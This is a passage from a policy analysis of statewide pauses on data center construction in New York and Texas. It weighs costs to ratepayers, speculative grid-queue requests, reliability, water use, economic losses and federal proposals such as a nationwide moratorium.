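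A better argument for a pause is that data centers that sign contracts before new rules take effect may keep the old terms for decades. Developers who expect stricter terms have a reason to hurry. In 2024, utilities in seven PJM states charged customers $4.3 billion for transmission projects to connect data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite. Delaware has paused new grid connections above 25 MW while it writes a rate for large customers. That pause addresses the problem directly and should end when the rate is ready. New York's Order addresses it less directly, because the freeze can end before any new rate exists.

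### Reliability and speculative requests

Grid planners have trouble preparing for data centers because they do not know how many will open. No one appears to have published the share of requested demand that developers eventually build in Texas, and the available figures measure different things:

- **New York:** the queue held 51 large projects totaling 12,670 MW in May 2026, according to the Regional Plan Association. NYISO expects just over 2,500 MW of new demand from such customers by 2035, about a fifth of the queue.
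- **Texas:** the 38.9 GW of announced projects in the model by Zhou and colleagues equals about 9% of the data center demand in ERCOT's 474 GW of requests.
- **Ohio:** after regulators approved stricter terms for data centers in July 2025, requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW.

None of these figures is a true build rate. New York's rests on a forecast that includes chip factories, and some of Ohio's remaining 13 GW may also disappear. Data centers that do open often use less power than they requested. ERCOT found in 2025 that those already running used about half. Still, all of these figures suggest that a state would overbuild badly if it built for every request in its queue.

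AEP Ohio tried both a freeze and a financial test. It stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023, but more than two years later it still had a queue of over 30 GW, since a freeze gives a speculative developer no reason to leave. The financial test came in new terms that require large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requested demand then fell by more than half within months. The freeze did keep developers from signing contracts under the old terms while regulators worked on the new ones.

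New York's freeze has the same limitation. The state's permit agency sets aside serious and speculative projects alike, and both can keep their places in the grid queue. Projects in the queue get little screening. The *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) from NYISO's market monitor describes the grid operator's role in connecting large customers as "largely informational". Requiring a deposit or minimum payment would do more to shorten the queue, and regulators could introduce either without stopping permits.

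Texas's audit is closer to a real test because ERCOT asks for evidence about each project. But it checks a developer's plans at only one moment, while a developer with a long contract has to keep paying if its plans change. Batch Zero's rules already required a deposit and sworn statements about each project's readiness, so Texas could have had much of the same screening without the Directive.

A statewide pause also applies to every location alike, although location greatly affects reliability. Zhou and colleagues added 5 GW of data centers at six places in their model of Texas without building any new plants or lines. In Houston, customers went without 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season. In Childress, a small town near the Panhandle, the shortfall was 18,700 gigawatt-hours, more than 500 times as much. With a grid study that shows this difference, the state can approve one project and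 refuse or delay the other.

Data centers could also reduce the strain by using less power during emergencies. After the model added enough plants and lines, extreme prices remained in only three to nine hours per season. The study did not test how much flexible data centers would help, but those hours are few enough for some operators to shift work elsewhere or run backup generators. In January 2026, PJM decided that large customers who bring no new supply may have to accept power cuts when the grid is under stress. Texas already has a similar rule under Senate Bill 6.

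A pause makes sense for reliability when a grid operator cannot tell whether it can safely serve the next customer. The pause should last as long as it takes to study the question and cover only the places where the answer is unclear. Longer delays make it harder for investors in power plants to know how much demand is coming. PJM's latest auction attracted only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity despite its high price. New Jersey's investigation attributes the low total to uncertainty about both data centers and PJM's rules, and a pause with no fixed end date adds to that uncertainty.

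### Water and the electricity needed to save it

Wayne Forward's *Data Centers FAQ* (2026), a guide for Michigan residents, puts an average data center's water use at around 300,000 gallons a day, about as much as 1,000 households. Very large centers can use 5 million gallons a day. Cooling technology explains much of the range, since evaporative systems need a constant supply of water while closed-loop and air-cooled systems need relatively little.

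The averages are of limited use to a town considering one project. Nguyen and Green write that most data centers use more than 10 million gallons a year, which could mean as little as 27,000 gallons a day, less than a tenth of the Michigan guide's average. They also report that Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, uses 980 million gallons a year, which they compare to the use of over 4 million homes. At the guide's rate of 300 gallons a day per household, the correct number is about 9,000. That is a lot for a small city's water system but little threat to a whole state's supply.

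Data centers that use less water for cooling usually use more electricity, because fans and compressors replace evaporation. The extra demand is greatest on hot afternoons, when the Texas grid has the least spare capacity. Gas and coal plants often need cooling water too, so generating the extra electricity may offset part of the water saving. A dry part of West Texas with plenty of solar power might reasonably require air cooling, while a town on Lake Ontario might prefer evaporative cooling because it uses less electricity.

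The rules for these choices need to vary by place. A state can limit water withdrawals, require a type of cooling or make operators report their water use while still processing permits. Florida took this approach in May with a law that sets conditions for data centers' water and electricity use.

Water is a better reason for a pause when several projects want to draw on the same aquifer. Each project may look harmless alone, and a state cannot set a sensible limit without knowing their total withdrawals. Dry wells are also much harder to fix than unfair electricity rates. But an aquifer lies under only some counties, so even this argument supports a regional pause on new withdrawals more than a statewide freeze.

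### What a pause costs

Industry estimates of the cost run into the billions of dollars. The most specific is BloombergNEF's early figure of up to $15 billion for the delay in Texas. However, a delayed project costs a town less than a lost one. A town that expects $5 million a year in property taxes would lose at most that amount if the project opened a year late, but would lose it every year if the developer went to another state.

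Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said in Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers* that some communities want data centers and that a statewide pause takes the choice away from them. *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026), by the independent Citizens Research Council of Michigan, is less opposed to regulation, but it also finds that a project can bring a community substantial property taxes and negotiated benefits. The council's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026) recommends that officials judge each proposal separately.

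Lost jobs are a weaker objection to a pause, since most of the jobs end with construction. Nguyen and Green describe a proposal at New York's STAMP industrial park, where developers sought at least $167 million in tax breaks for 200 jobs, or more than $800,000 per job. The state had already spent about $100 million preparing the site. A pause still costs construction workers a year of wages on each delayed project.

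A state with tax breaks as large as Texas's also gives up less by pausing. Projects that open later claim their exemptions later, so the state budget may lose little from a delay, or even gain. Local governments that rely on property taxes have more to lose.

How much a pause costs therefore depends largely on whether developers wait or leave. Nobody appears to have published a count of projects that left New York or Texas because of the pauses. Evidence on whether tax breaks influence where developers build gives an indirect clue, but it conflicts. Nguyen and Green quote a Microsoft executive who could not recall choosing any site because of tax incentives, while the Citizens Research Council of Michigan says state tax policy prompted Michigan's boom in very large data centers. Most developers care more about access to power and permits than about tax breaks, so a long pause would probably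 drive at least some projects elsewhere.

In a July report described by Utility Dive, the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that moratoriums and other opposition could weaken the credit quality of data center projects. That could raise borrowing costs for a state's projects even after its pause has ended.

A state that pauses data centers can still be affected by projects that move elsewhere. If a developer takes a project from New York to Pennsylvania, it adds demand to PJM's grid, which trades power with New York's. Food & Water Watch itself says that demand outside New York affects prices in the state. Watten and colleagues found no significant effect of data centers on prices in neighboring states, but they describe their evidence as weak. New York would avoid the project's use of land and water, but it would lose the tax revenue and still share some of the effect on power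 prices.

Developers can also stay in the state without connecting to the grid, as the owners of the Pecos County project in Texas plan to do by using a private gas plant. This spares other customers the cost of new lines, but the developer still competes with utilities for scarce turbines. A state that pauses grid connections without reviewing private plants may end up with more gas plants and less control over where they are built.

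### The national argument

The Trump administration treats fast data center construction as a matter of economic growth and competition with China. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 MW. Supporters of this policy argue that projects refused in the United States will go abroad. Representative Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, told Axios that even tax incentives were worth keeping for this reason.

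The objection that a pause would push data centers overseas is weak in New York, because developers can build in other states. It is stronger in Texas, where developers plan to build about a quarter of the country's AI infrastructure, and other states would struggle to provide that much land and power quickly. Even in Texas, a delay of a few months is unlikely to send many projects overseas, since building a large data center takes years in any country.

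The administration has also accepted part of the critics' argument about electricity bills. In January 2026 it joined a bipartisan group of 13 governors in pressing PJM to make technology companies bid for 15-year contracts that would pay for new power plants. On March 4, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the cost of the companies' energy use. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, according to Latitude Media. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants a separate auction for data centers that do not bring their own supply.

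House Republicans proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act to turn the pledge into law. It would require state regulators to consider a federal standard for recovering the cost of grid upgrades from large customers. Microsoft and Google endorsed the bill, but the Data Center Coalition did not. As described, the bill would not override either governor's pause, because regulators would only have to consider the standard, and the bill covers who pays for the grid, not whether a state must issue a permit.

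Other federal efforts to limit state power over AI have also left states room to restrict data centers. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked advisers to draft a bill overriding many of them. Under Trump's order, the bill should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Two months earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked federal energy regulators to take authority over connecting customers above 20 MW to high-voltage lines. That could weaken a pause on connections in New York, but it would not affect environmental permits there. Those regulators have little authority over the Texas grid. The federal government would need a new law from Congress or a successful lawsuit to override the Order itself.

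Trump has suggested a simpler response, working with the states that want data centers. This fits his aim of building quickly and would make a pause more expensive for a state that imposed one alone. It does little for households in the states that take the projects, unless those states have rules on who pays.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have instead proposed a bill that would pause all new data center construction nationwide. A national pause would keep developers from playing states against each other, and no state would lose tax revenue to its neighbor. But it would treat a project with its own power supply on an old industrial site the same as one that strains a small town's aquifer, and it would apply even in communities that want the projects. It would also make Van Duyne's warning about projects moving abroad more plausible,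 because developers could no longer choose another state.

The arguments about utility bills and water do not require a halt on that scale. Congress could set minimum terms for grid costs across the country, which would also discourage developers from looking for the state with the weakest rules. A national pause would make more sense if Congress needed time to write those terms and expected developers to rush ahead of them. Trump could veto the bill. If it does not pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce it.
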